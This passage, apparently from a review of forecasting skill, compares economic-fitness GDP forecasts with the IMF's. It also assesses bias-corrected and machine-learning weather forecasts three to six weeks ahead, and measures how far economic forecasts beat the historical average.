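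They described each country by its GDP per person and its "fitness", a measure of competitiveness calculated from exports. Pietronero, Cristelli and colleagues (2017), in *Economic Complexity*, give the equations. A country's fitness F is the sum of the complexities Q of the products it exports competitively. The complexity of a product depends in turn on the fitness of the countries that export it:

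Q = 1 ÷ (sum of 1/F over those countries)

A computer starts with equal values and repeats both calculations, rescaling the results each time, until they settle. The least fit exporter has the most influence on a product's complexity. If only one country with a fitness of 2 exports a product, its complexity is 2 before rescaling. If a country with a fitness of 0.1 exports it too, the complexity falls to about 0.1. Oil scores low because countries with low fitness export it, even though the United States and Norway do too.

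To make a forecast, the researcher places the country on a chart of fitness against GDP per person, finds past countries that were near the same point, and averages their growth over the following five years, giving closer matches more weight. *Complexity of products* (Angelini and Di Matteo, 2018) proved that this procedure, originally run by repeated random sampling, converges on a standard statistical technique called kernel regression. As *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019) explains, the 2018 method also blends in the country's own growth over the previous five years, weighting each of the two estimates in inverse proportion to its standard deviation. If the estimate from similar countries is 4% a year with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate from the country's own record is 7% with a standard deviation of 2, the forecast is 5%. The method therefore combines momentum with a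 base rate from a narrow reference class.

According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), the test compared the new forecasts with those of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for 169 countries over several five-year periods. Sapienza University, where Pietronero worked, reported that the new forecasts were 25% more accurate on average. Their errors were also uncorrelated with the IMF's, which suggests that combining the two could improve on both.

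Other comparisons give different margins. Pietronero and colleagues reported that an earlier version of the method had an average error of 1.97 percentage points of annual growth, against 2.03 for the IMF, a difference well within the margin of error. Its root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 15% lower than the IMF's. *Forecasting countries' gross domestic product from patent data* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger advantage in 223 forecasts, with an average error of 2.17 points against 3.22. But its three test periods, 2008–13, 2009–14 and 2010–15, share most of the same years. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) also found that the IMF's forecasts for two to five years ahead tended to be too high in that period, so any method that forecast lower growth would have had an advantage.

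The economic version of a window is a region of the chart. Where fitness was high, past countries had mostly moved in similar directions, and the researchers called this region "laminar", after smooth flow in a fluid. Where fitness was low, countries' paths scattered, and they called the region "chaotic". Cristelli, Tacchella and colleagues (2017), in *On the predictability of growth*, found that forecasts were worse for countries outside the laminar group. Pietronero and colleagues give the average errors, in percentage points of annual growth:

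| Forecast | All countries | Laminar | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past countries | 2.01 | 1.81 | 2.26 |
| Similar past countries plus own trend | 1.97 | 1.94 | 2.08 |

Adding a country's own trend improved forecasts in the chaotic region and worsened them in the laminar one, which makes sense if a country's own record is more useful when similar countries disagree. The IMF's forecasts were also better for the laminar countries, so these economies seem easier to forecast by other methods too. However, these comparisons use errors rather than skill scores. If growth varies less among laminar countries, a forecast of their average growth would also have a smaller error.

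Some of the strongest evidence against the fitness measure comes from *Forecasting the countries' gross domestic product growth* (Angelini, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Tacchella and Pietronero co-wrote. It compared versions of the method that used different variables. At five years and beyond, the version that used only GDP per person had the lowest average error, although the differences between versions were smaller than the sampling noise. Except at a horizon of one year, all of them easily beat the assumption that a country's last growth rate would continue. Most of the gain at five years therefore seems to come from averaging over countries with similar incomes, and fitness adds little.

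It is also uncertain where the predictable region lies. Angelini and colleagues note that the fitness method is less accurate for developed countries than for developing ones, partly because developed countries have such similar fitness scores. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that high-fitness countries are the predictable ones. Ye and colleagues replaced fitness with a measure of how widely other countries cite a country's patents, and found no clearly chaotic region. With only about 200 countries to learn from, it is hard to tell which of these patterns will hold for the next five years.

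## Which methods improve weather forecasts three to six weeks ahead?

In real-time tests, correcting the output of existing models and combining several of them have improved forecasts at this range most reliably. New machine-learning models have also helped, mostly with rain and at the longest horizons. All of these improvements have been small.

### Scoring a forecast with five categories

The main contest for this range scores forecasts with the ranked probability skill score (RPSS), using five ordered categories. For temperature, the categories run from the coldest fifth of past weeks at that place and time of year to the warmest fifth. Climatology gives each category a 20% chance.

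Suppose a forecaster gives the five categories, from coldest to warmest, chances of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%. For each category, the score uses a running total, the chance that the week falls in that category or a colder one. If the week falls in the fourth category, the correct totals are 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100%.

| | Coldest | Second | Third | Fourth | Warmest | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
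| Forecast | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.365 |
| Climatology | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.600 |
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |

The RPSS for this week is 1 − 0.365/0.600, or 0.39. If the week had been in the coldest fifth, the errors would have been 1.765 and 1.200, giving a score of −0.47. Because the errors are calculated from running totals, missing by four categories lowers the score more than missing by one.

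To score a whole season, ECMWF's *Evaluation System* adds up the errors over all weeks and places before dividing the forecast's total by climatology's, which gives a more meaningful comparison than averaging the weekly scores. If the true chances of the two extreme categories were 10% and 30%, with warmth favoured in half the weeks and cold in the others, a forecaster who always stated the chances exactly right would have an average error of 0.735. Climatology's would be 0.80, so the RPSS would be only 0.08. With true chances of about 14% and 26%, it would be 0.03.

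### A real-time contest

A test on past dates always leaves some doubt, because the people who design a method know how those weeks turned out. In August 2025 ECMWF started the AI Weather Quest, in which teams submit forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Every week they give probabilities for five categories of temperature, rainfall and air pressure across the globe, for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. ECMWF scores temperature and rainfall over land only. It sets the category boundaries from 100 past weeks, using five dates around the target date in each of 20 years.

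To get a score for a 13-week season, a team must submit forecasts from the same model every week. ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025) lists 13 eligible entries for the autumn, and Loegel, Talib and colleagues (2026), in *AI Weather Quest at mid-year*, list 18 for the winter. ECMWF's *March-May Awards Webinar* (2026) gives the spring figure and the number of teams that beat climatology on average over the three variables:

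| Season | Eligible entries | Above climatology, days 19–25 | Above climatology, days 26–32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–November 2025 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| December 2025–February 2026 | 18 | 7 | 7 |
| March–May 2026 | 18 | 11 | 10 |

In the first two seasons, most eligible entries did worse than climatology, which assigns a 20% probability to every category. More than 45 teams competed in the first year. ECMWF (2026) reviewed that year and reported that the number of teams and models above climatology had grown over successive seasons.

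The reason for the improvement is less clear. At the spring webinar, ECMWF credited model development, because two benchmark models showed no sign that the weather had become easier to predict. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) then attributed much of the increase to new participants' models. Among models that had taken part in at least 80% of the weeks, the number above climatology stayed fairly stable. Skill was also particularly strong during some recent heatwaves and an ENSO event, the swing in Pacific temperatures that includes El Niño. The field as a whole has improved, but there is little evidence that most teams have improved their own models.

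### Why a good model can score below zero

Uncorrected forecasts from ECMWF's physics model, which is widely considered the best in the world, scored worse than climatology on two of the three variables in 2024. The MicroEnsemble team, led by Microsoft, presented these scores at the autumn webinar. PoET is a neural network that processes all the runs in ECMWF's ensemble together and adjusts them.

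| | Uncorrected, from day 19 | PoET, from day 19 | Uncorrected, from day 26 | PoET, from day 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | −0.076 | 0.189 | −0.098 | 0.167 |
| Pressure | −0.090 | 0.098 | −0.117 | 0.066 |
| Rainfall | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.028 |

PoET used the same physics runs, so those runs must have contained useful information about temperature and pressure that systematic errors had hidden. If a model is consistently a degree too cold in some region, too many of its runs fall in the cold categories.

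Forecasting centres routinely correct a model's constant bias by comparing each run with what the same model usually produces for that time of year, instead of with observations. A run counts as "cold" only if it is colder than the model's norm. This correction leaves the forecast's confidence unchanged, even where the model has often been wrong.

Even a perfect model loses some skill if it has few runs. With 50 runs, the share in each category differs from the true probability by chance, which lowers the RPSS by about 1/50, or 0.02, at these low levels of skill. With 1,000 runs, the loss is 0.001. A loss of 0.02 would hardly matter for tomorrow's forecast, but at four weeks it can be as large as the forecast's skill.

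### Probabilistic bias correction, step by step

The contest's winning entry in both the autumn and the winter used probabilistic bias correction (PBC). *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full. It adjusts the output of any model, separately for each place and category boundary.

If 40 of a model's 100 runs put a week in the driest fifth, the starting forecast is a 40% chance that the week will be that dry. PBC then corrects this forecast in two ways.

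The first part, Debias++, subtracts the model's average past error from today's forecast. It calculates that error by comparing the average probability the model gave for similar dates in the previous 20 years with how often the event happened. If the model gave an average of 25% and the event happened 20% of the time, the error is 5 points, and today's 40% becomes 35%. Similar dates are those within 14, 28 or 35 days of the target date's place in the calendar, and the method uses whichever window gave the smallest error over the last three years.

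The second part, Persistence++, is a linear regression:

probability = a + b × climatology + c × latest week + d × earlier week + e × model forecast

Climatology is how often the event happened on that date in the previous 20 years. Each of the two recent weeks counts as 1 if it was in the driest fifth and 0 otherwise. The later week is the last full week of observations available, and the other is from a few weeks earlier. The regression finds the five weights that would have given the smallest squared error on past dates.

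Suppose the weights at one place are a = 0, b = 0.65, c = 0.10, d = 0.05 and e = 0.20. Climatology is 20%, the latest week was very dry and the earlier one was not. The forecast is then 0.13 + 0.10 + 0 + 0.08, or 31%. PBC averages this with the 35% from the first part, for a final forecast of 33%. (It also repairs any impossible results, such as a lower chance of being in the driest two fifths than in the driest one, but these are rare.)

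The regression uses past results to estimate separate weights for momentum, the base rate and the physics model, and these weights can differ between places such as the Sahel and Scotland. In the simple blend of persistence and the average, a single correlation set both weights. Where a model has been useless, e will be close to zero and its 40% will barely affect the forecast. The regression minimises the same squared errors that make up the RPSS, so the method trains directly for the score used to evaluate it.

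### How much PBC adds

Guan and colleagues first tested PBC on ECMWF forecasts for 2016 to 2024, retraining it for each date using only data available by then. The standard correction gave temperature skill of 0.07 to 0.10, and PBC raised it by 26 to 37%, or about 0.02 to 0.03. Pressure skill was 0.06 to 0.11 with the standard correction, and PBC raised it by 16 to 32%. For rainfall, the uncorrected forecasts had a skill of 0.023. The standard correction reduced this to nearly zero, while PBC tripled it to about 0.07. PBC did better than the standard correction at 98% of grid points for rainfall and at about 90% for temperature and pressure.

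Most of the improvement came from the regression, Persistence++, which on its own beat the standard correction on every target except pressure in the later week. Debias++ made a smaller difference. Averaging the two gave better results across all variables and horizons.

The real-time results are consistent with this. MicroEnsemble's entry, MicroDuet, applies PBC to ECMWF's ensemble for rainfall, to PoET for pressure and to both for temperature. In autumn 2025 it came first for every variable at both horizons. Its rainfall skill was 0.06 to 0.07, while the models from all six national and international centres in the comparison scored below zero, even after the standard correction. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) found that MicroDuet beat ECMWF's physics model by a statistically significant margin on all three variables over the autumn and winter. In the spring,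 though, CMAandFDU, a joint team from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University, came first.

PBC also works on machine-learning models. Applied to 2025 forecasts from AIFS-SUBS, ECMWF's AI model for this range, it raised the average RPSS over all variables and horizons from 0.03 to about 0.06. If the skill were spread evenly over all weeks, the chance of one extreme category would fall from about 14% to about 11%, and the chance of the other would rise from about 26% to about 29%.

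### What a score this small is worth

Suppose a relief agency can spend $25,000 to prepare for a week in the wettest fifth, which would otherwise cost it $100,000. With only the base rate of 20%, the expected loss is $20,000, so the agency doesn't prepare. If it had forecasts with an RPSS of 0.08, which put the chance at 30% in half the weeks and 10% in the rest, it would prepare in the 30% weeks, and its average cost per week would fall to $17,500. Perfect forecasts would cut the average to $5,000.

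A saving of an eighth is worthwhile for a forecast that costs little to produce. But if preparing cost $35,000, the agency would never prepare, and if it cost $5,000, it would prepare every week. The forecast would be worth nothing in either case because it would never change the decision. Forecasts like these help only people whose preparations cost between 10% and 30% of the loss they prevent. Real forecasts are also more skillful in some weeks than in others, so a few weeks with a strong signal may provide much of the value.

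Guan and colleagues evaluated forecasts of extreme rain in the regions surrounding more than 2,400 floods between 2016 and 2026, using a two-category score related to the RPSS. The uncorrected ECMWF model scored 0.04 to 0.06, and PBC improved on that by 76 to 92%. For the 88 most severe floods, the improvement was 86 to 150%. These figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat. The test included only weeks when a flood began, so a forecast that exaggerated the chance of extreme rain everywhere would also have scored well, because its false alarms elsewhere would not have counted. The scores for extremes over all dates from 2016 to 2024 avoid this problem, and they also improved. Skill for extreme heat, for example, rose by 51% from a baseline of 0.07.

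They also mention a cold outbreak in the eastern United States in mid-December 2025, which MicroDuet picked up in its forecast for days 26 to 32 and ECMWF's corrected model missed. It illustrates well what people want from such forecasts, but it's a single case.

### Averaging several models

Six centres' rainfall forecasts each scored below zero in autumn 2025, but the average of those forecasts had positive skill. It scored roughly 0.03 at the shorter horizon, about half of MicroDuet's score, and roughly 0.02 at the longer one, about a third of MicroDuet's.

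Averaging six forecasts that are each worse than climatology can produce one that is better, because the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance among them. If six models each score −0.03, and the variance among their forecasts is 6% of climatology's squared error, their average scores 0.03. Models with similar faults produce forecasts that vary less, so averaging them helps less.

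The average is hard to beat. In the winter season, MicroDuet was the only model from 37 teams that outperformed it on all three variables. CMAandFDU, the spring winner, also combines models. One of its entries is a weighted mean of three machine-learning models and the physics models of four centres. To explain why it combines them, the team showed two spring forecasts. In one, its machine-learning forecast was better for rainfall, and in the other, ECMWF's physics model was better for temperature.

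### AI models made for longer forecasts

Machine-learning models that forecast well for ten days don't necessarily forecast well at four weeks. They predict a few hours ahead, feed the result back in as the new starting point and repeat, so small biases can build up. Fahamu, a team from a regional climate centre in Kenya, ran ECMWF's medium-range AI model out to the contest's horizons for about $40 of computing per forecast. In the autumn, its weekly rainfall scores ranged from −1.00 to −1.45, which means its errors were at least twice as large as climatology's. Its temperature and pressure scores were close to zero.

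Drift explains at least some of this. De Burgh-Day, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction*, tested two other medium-range models, GraphCast and FourCastNetV2, for 1981 to 2018. They measured each forecast as a departure from that model's own average, which removes steady drift. In weeks 3 and 4, a single run of either model was about as good as a single run of the Australian weather service's physics model, which is the fairer comparison, but not as good as the average of the physics model's nine runs. Both models had trained on much of that period, so the test favoured them, though a shorter test on more recent dates gave similar results.

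ECMWF built AIFS-SUBS to deal with these problems. According to Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, the model forecasts in steps of one day instead of six hours, so errors have fewer steps in which to accumulate. It also includes more of the stratosphere, where some of the slow signals come from. The team left 2007 to 2011 out of the training data and tested the model on those years.

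Overall, AIFS-SUBS performed about as well as ECMWF's physics model from week 2 to week 6. It was clearly better on one measure, the rain-cloud component of the Madden-Julian Oscillation, which it predicted with a correlation above 0.5 for 33 days, compared with 25 for the physics model. Its lead was smaller on the standard index of the oscillation, which also includes winds. It was notably worse on tropical temperatures in weeks 5 and 6, perhaps because it has no ocean component. The comparison covered five years, which contain few independent episodes of the oscillation, and Schloer and colleagues caution that the eight-day gain may not hold in other periods.

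A sister version that entered the contest also performed about as well as the physics model over 29 weeks, doing worse on temperature and better on rainfall. The more practical advantage of AIFS-SUBS may be that it uses about 200 times less energy per run than the physics model, although it also works at a much coarser resolution. With that saving, ECMWF could do around 1,000 runs, which would recover most of the skill that small ensembles lose to chance.

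### Predicting only the slow part

Most AI weather models are trained to reproduce the whole weather map. At four weeks most of that map is unpredictable, so much of the training goes into details that no model could get right. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) tried a different training target.

In their model, a network called the encoder compresses a week of global weather, land and ocean data into a set of numbers. A second network uses one week's numbers to predict the next week's. The training error depends only on how well it predicts these numbers, so training doesn't push the encoder to keep details of individual storms that don't help predict the following week. But the encoder could also make prediction easy by giving every week the same numbers, which would be useless for forecasting. To guard against this, the targets come from a separate copy of the encoder that changes only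 slowly during training. To make a forecast, the model steps forward a week at a time to week 6, and other networks translate the results back into temperature, pressure and rainfall.

Dong and Mengaldo compared it with ECMWF's physics model on 102 start dates between December 2023 and November 2025. Their version of the RPSS removes the penalty for small ensembles, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from the contest.

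| | Days 15–21 | Days 22–28 | Days 29–35 | Days 36–42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, ECMWF | 0.092 | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.031 |
| Temperature, S2S-JEPA | 0.079 | 0.058 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Pressure, ECMWF | 0.152 | 0.075 | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| Pressure, S2S-JEPA | 0.078 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Rainfall, ECMWF | 0.048 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Rainfall, S2S-JEPA | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.015 |

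S2S-JEPA is less skillful at first on every variable but loses skill more slowly. Its advantage is statistically significant for rainfall in the last two periods and for temperature in the last one. The temperature scores exclude the long-term warming trend, because otherwise a model could gain skill just by predicting above-normal temperatures every week. The contest compares forecasts with a 20-year record that isn't adjusted for this trend, so some of the temperature skill there may come from warming.

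The best evidence for the idea is a controlled comparison in which Dong and Mengaldo trained the same kind of network on the same data to predict the weather maps directly. In week 1, this network did slightly better than S2S-JEPA, with an average correlation of 0.623 against 0.609. By week 6, its correlation had fallen to 0.120, while S2S-JEPA's was 0.219. Other groups have made predicting full maps work with different designs, so Dong and Mengaldo don't conclude that it is always a mistake.

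SBUHybrid, a team at Stony Brook University, also concentrates on large-scale patterns, but uses a simple linear model. The model relates indices of El Niño, the Madden-Julian Oscillation and the broad circulation to the weather in weeks 3 and 4. Observations cover too few years to estimate such weak relationships reliably, so the team used 100 climate simulations of 1950 to 2022, or about 7,300 simulated years. To make a forecast, it feeds the model recent observations and ECMWF's forecasts of the large-scale patterns. The team reports that this works particularly well for rainfall, where chance plays a large part and a large sample helps average it out. However, any errors in the climate model's relationships will carry over into the forecasts.

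### Better models or better correction?

So far, correcting and combining forecasts has improved them more than building new models has. Replacing ECMWF's physics model with AIFS-SUBS barely changes the average score, while applying PBC to AIFS-SUBS doubles it. Talib and colleagues found that very few machine-learning entries significantly beat the leading physics models, and that those that did used physics forecasts as an input. The best purely data-driven entry had a significant advantage only for rainfall.

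PBC can remove a bias or tone down an overconfident forecast, but it cannot recover a signal that is missing from both the model runs and the recent observations. A better model can preserve more of the signal at the longest horizons, as S2S-JEPA did. But the ECMWF model it was compared with had only the standard correction, and Guan and colleagues tested PBC no further than day 32. It is therefore unclear whether S2S-JEPA would still be ahead of a fully corrected physics model in weeks 5 and 6.

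## How far ahead do economic forecasts beat the historical average?

Forecasts of quarterly GDP growth in large, rich economies beat the historical average for about two quarters ahead. Forecasts of yearly inflation appear to beat it for three quarters, but mainly because part of the year's inflation has already happened when forecasters make them. In up to half of countries, the IMF's growth forecasts for two to five years ahead do worse than the country's own past average.

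### The content horizon

Weather forecasters know roughly how many days ahead their forecasts are useful, but in the 1990s economists had few such figures. Galbraith (1999) proposed a way to get them in *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*. He defined a forecast's content as the percentage by which its mean squared error is lower than that of the historical average, and the content horizon as the point beyond which content is zero or negative. Because content can fade for a long time without reaching zero, a forecaster may prefer to set a minimum, such as 5%.

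Suppose four fifths of any departure from average growth carries over to the next quarter. The correlation r between growth now and growth in the target quarter is then 0.8 after one quarter and 0.26 after six. The best forecast's content is r², or 7% after six quarters and 4% after seven, so the 5% content horizon is six quarters. If only two fifths carried over, the horizon would be one quarter. Real forecasts can have negative content because the forecaster has to estimate r as well as the average, and at long horizons the error in estimating r hurts the forecast more than the information about current growth helps it.

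Galbraith forecast each series from its own past. He found a content horizon of about two quarters for GDP growth in the United States and Canada, about 40 months for US inflation, and about 24 months for Canadian inflation. More data did little to extend the horizon for growth. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, tried models that condense up to 229 economic series into a few common factors, but the content of their GDP forecasts still fell below 5% after one quarter. Brisson, Campbell and Galbraith (2003), in *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices*, found that such models made short-range forecasts of output and investment more accurate but did not extend the horizon.

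Economists often forecast much further ahead than this. Galbraith and Tkacz surveyed about 80 published studies and found that the typical study of US GDP made forecasts up to eight quarters ahead, and at least one went up to 40. A long forecast may simply approach the historical average, which doesn't necessarily make it wrong, but readers may not realise that it tells them nothing more than the average would.

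### Two tests of professional forecasts

A forecast can beat the average over a few years by luck. *How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) develops two statistical tests that allow for this. The first compares the forecasts' mean squared error with the variance of the outcomes, which is the mean squared error of always forecasting their average. The second checks whether forecasts and outcomes are positively correlated. Both tests start with the current quarter, whose figures are not yet published, and move one quarter ahead at a time until the forecasts fail the test. The last horizon that passes is the estimated content horizon.

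The tests can disagree when forecasts are biased. If forecasters correctly predict which quarters will be stronger but are always two points too high, their errors may exceed the variance even though the correlation is strong. Like the uncorrected weather models, such forecasts contain information that a correction could recover.

Breitung and Knüppel applied the tests to the average forecasts of professionals surveyed by Consensus Economics, mostly from 1996 to 2016. The table gives the content horizon in quarters, counting the current quarter as zero.

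| | GDP growth, error test | GDP growth, correlation test | Yearly inflation, error test | Yearly inflation, correlation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Euro area | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Germany | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Italy | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| France | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Median | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

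The forecasters seem to have known that their information didn't extend to longer horizons. In 2016, their longer-range forecasts of US inflation settled at about 2.3%, almost exactly the average for the whole period.

The figures for Japan leave out the quarters affected by large rises in sales tax. With those quarters included, inflation forecasts passed both tests at six quarters, the longest horizon in the survey. Governments usually announce such rises well in advance, so forecasters know when the higher tax will raise prices. A scheduled event can therefore make a quarter predictable from much further ahead than current economic conditions can.

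### Why yearly rates look more predictable

Inflation forecasts seem to beat the historical average further ahead than GDP forecasts do, partly because the survey asks for GDP growth over one quarter but for inflation over a full year. A yearly rate is roughly the sum of four quarterly rates, and a forecaster may already know some of them.

Suppose quarterly inflation is pure noise that nobody can predict. A forecaster adds up the quarters already published and uses the average for the rest. The squared error then comes only from the unknown quarters:

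| Yearly rate for | Known quarters | Unknown quarters | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| One quarter ahead | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Two quarters ahead | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Three quarters ahead | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Someone with no ability to predict inflation would therefore have a content horizon of two quarters. The professionals in the survey usually also know inflation for at least the first month of the current quarter, which gives them a little skill at three quarters. Their median horizon of three quarters is thus no better than someone with the same data and no forecasting ability would achieve. Breitung and Knüppel conclude that forecasts of inflation in a single quarter may be useful only for the current quarter, which would make inflation harder to forecast than GDP growth.

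That seems to contradict Galbraith's horizons of two to three years for inflation. Overlapping quarters cannot fully explain the difference, because Galbraith and Tkacz found that forecasts still beat the historical average at 36 months even for inflation measured over a single month. They suggest another reason, that average inflation may have changed during the period they studied, 1969 to 2004.

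For example, suppose inflation averages 8% for the first half of a record and 2% for the second, with noise that has a variance of 1. The average over the whole record is 5%, and its squared error is 1 + 3², or 10. Persistence has a squared error of only 2, so its skill is 0.8 at almost any horizon. Yet within either half, persistence has twice the squared error of that half's own average. Its skill comes from distinguishing the high-inflation era from the low-inflation one, not from predicting which years within an era will have higher inflation. Breitung and Knüppel's sample begins after inflation had come down in most of these countries, so it mainly tests whether forecasts can predict differences within an era.

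### The IMF's five-year forecasts

Every April and October, the IMF forecasts growth in nearly all of its 190 member countries for the current calendar year and the next five. Celasun and colleagues evaluated the forecasts for 2004 to 2017. In the median advanced economy, the typical error was about 0.7 percentage points for forecasts made in October of the year being forecast. It was about 1.8 points for forecasts made 18 months earlier, and stayed near that level up to five years ahead.

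Data already published for some quarters may explain most of this rise. Growth in average GDP from one calendar year to the next depends on seven quarterly growth rates, from the second quarter of the first year to the last quarter of the second, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. By October, figures for the first five are usually available. The squared weights sum to 44, so if the quarters were independent and nobody could forecast the last two, the remaining squared error would be (2² + 1²) ÷ 44, or 11% of the total. The typical error would then be about 34% of its long-range level, compared with 39% for the IMF. The comparison is rough, because statisticians revise the published figures and growth in one quarter is not independent of growth in the next. Still, a forecaster using only the published data and the historical average might have had a similar record.

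Celasun and colleagues also compared the forecasts with each country's average growth up to the date of the forecast. This is fairer than using the average of the whole period, which no forecaster could have known. In the median advanced economy, the IMF's April forecast for the following year was already no better than the past average. Across all countries, forecasts three to five years ahead were still slightly better than the average in the median country, but worse in close to half. Breitung and Knüppel (2021) added a similar comparison to their study and still found little information in forecasts beyond two to four quarters ahead.

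Forecasts can beat the historical average even when their errors are large. For developing countries that export fuel, the IMF's typical error in forecasting growth three to five years ahead was about 3.7 points, the largest for any type of economy. But growth in these countries varies so much that the past average was even less accurate, and the IMF's advantage over it was among the largest.

In the median country, the IMF's longer growth forecasts were too high by about 0.3 points at two years and 0.5 at three to five. Correcting this bias would help only a little. If a forecast with a typical error of 1.8 points is 0.5 too high on average, removing the bias reduces the error only to about 1.73, because most of the squared error comes from misses in both directions. The bias may arise partly because the IMF assumes that weak economies will recover. In about a third of advanced economies,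 growth fell short of the forecast when the IMF thought the economy had spare capacity.

### Do these results make longer forecasts pointless?

Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *The trouble with predictions*, give three reasons why central banks might still publish projections three years ahead. The first is that the tests may miss weak information in a small sample. In one of their simulations, forecasts contained a little information at every horizon tested, up to four periods ahead, but the tests detected it that far ahead in only 1 to 3% of runs and most often put the limit at one period. A limit of two quarters is therefore evidence that forecasts further ahead contain little information, but it does not prove that they contain none.

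Testing forecasts across many countries provides less evidence than it seems to. Celasun and colleagues found that when the IMF misjudged China's growth five years ahead, it tended to err in the same direction for almost 40% of other economies. A few global surprises can therefore largely determine the accuracy of forecasts for dozens of countries.

The second reason is that the average may have changed. The tests assume a constant average, but if growth has permanently slowed, a forecaster who recognises this can beat the old average for years. This is a good reason to make long-range forecasts, but the IMF's record between 2004 and 2017 gives little sign that forecasters could recognise such changes reliably. In advanced economies, growth after the 2008 financial crisis stayed weaker than they had expected.

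A projection may also be a scenario instead of a forecast. The euro area's central banks base their projections on an assumed path for interest rates, and these projections can show how the economy might respond to that path. If rates follow a different path, the projection can still be useful even if it is inaccurate. But a company that uses the published growth figure to plan an investment is treating it as a forecast, and for that purpose the historical average may work just as well.

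Both evaluations end before the pandemic and the inflation that followed. Celasun and colleagues also left out 2009, along with years of war and major natural disaster, to judge forecasts under normal conditions. Someone preparing for a crisis would want those years included.

A shock like the pandemic would probably widen the gap in skill between short and long horizons. In a hypothetical sample, 79 ordinary quarters have a variance of 1, and output falls by 10 standard deviations in one further quarter. A year-ahead forecast with a skill of 0.10 in ordinary quarters misses the fall completely, and its overall skill drops to about 0.04. A forecast made during the quarter, with an ordinary skill of 0.70, captures most of the fall and is off by only 2 standard deviations, so its overall skill rises to about 0.85. A long burst of inflation could instead lengthen the measured content horizon,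 even if forecasters had become no better at predicting turning points. Few people may foresee its start, but once it is under way, forecasting that inflation will persist beats using the old average until the burst ends.

### Ten to fifty years ahead

Forecasters looking decades ahead usually predict an average, such as mean growth over the next 25 years, and few expect to improve much on simple models. It is more useful to ask how far the outcome could differ from the forecast. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) tested whether simple models give wide enough ranges.

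The study used about 150 years of data on ten economic variables in up to 18 countries. Starting with the first 48 years of each series, it calculated a range that should have a 68% chance of containing the average of the next 10, 25 or 50 years. It then moved forward a year and repeated the calculation until the data ran out. If a model's ranges are right, about 68% of outcomes fall inside them.

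The table gives the median percentage for three of their six models. The blend starts from the current value and moves towards the historical average at a rate estimated from the data.

| Variables and model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, inflation and similar: historical average | 50 | 42 | 27 |
| Growth, inflation and similar: blend | 70 | 66 | 54 |
| Growth, inflation and similar: persistence | 95 | 98 | 100 |
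| Interest rates and similar: historical average | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Interest rates and similar: blend | 55 | 40 | 31 |
| Interest rates and similar: persistence | 70 | 72 | 78 |

The historical-average model gives ranges that are far too narrow because it treats every year as an independent draw around a fixed average. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 3 points, then with 50 years of data the model gives a 68% chance that the next 50-year average will be within 0.6 points of the past one. But if the underlying average can itself shift between half-centuries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the true chance is only about 45%. Averaging cancels out short-term variation, which makes a season easier to forecast than a week, but it doesn't remove slow changes, so it can make a forecaster overconfident about a half-century.

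The ranges from persistence forecasts almost always contained average growth and inflation, but at ten years they were typically more than six times as wide as those from the historical average. On a score that penalises both width and misses, persistence did about three times as badly as the historical average. But for interest rates, which can stay high or low for decades, it did roughly twice as well at ten years.

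Lunsford and West judge the best models reasonably reliable at 10 and 25 years, but none at 50. The median for persistence was 78%, but in half of the series the figure was below 44% or above 89%. The evidence is also limited, because a country's record contains at most ten separate test periods of 10 years, four of 25 and two of 50.

These ranges matter for public pensions. The US Social Security Administration projects the economy 75 years ahead in low-cost, intermediate and high-cost scenarios. An earlier version of the study, Lunsford and West (2021), compared the ranges between the low-cost and high-cost scenarios with its own 68% ranges at 25 years. They were similar for growth and productivity, but the official ranges were narrower for inflation and long-term interest rates. The official central projection for interest rates was 4.1%, according to Lunsford and West (2023), above the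 3.7% top of the persistence model's range.

Kashin, King and Soneji compared past projections with outcomes in *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts* (2015). They found little bias until 2000. After that, the errors mostly made the pension funds look healthier than they turned out to be, and the informal uncertainty ranges became less accurate. The agency also runs a separate model that produces probabilities. According to the Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), this model has allowed for uncertainty about the long-run averages themselves since 2021. The historical-average model in Lunsford and West's test largely lacked this feature.

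## How far should a medium-term forecast be pulled towards the average?

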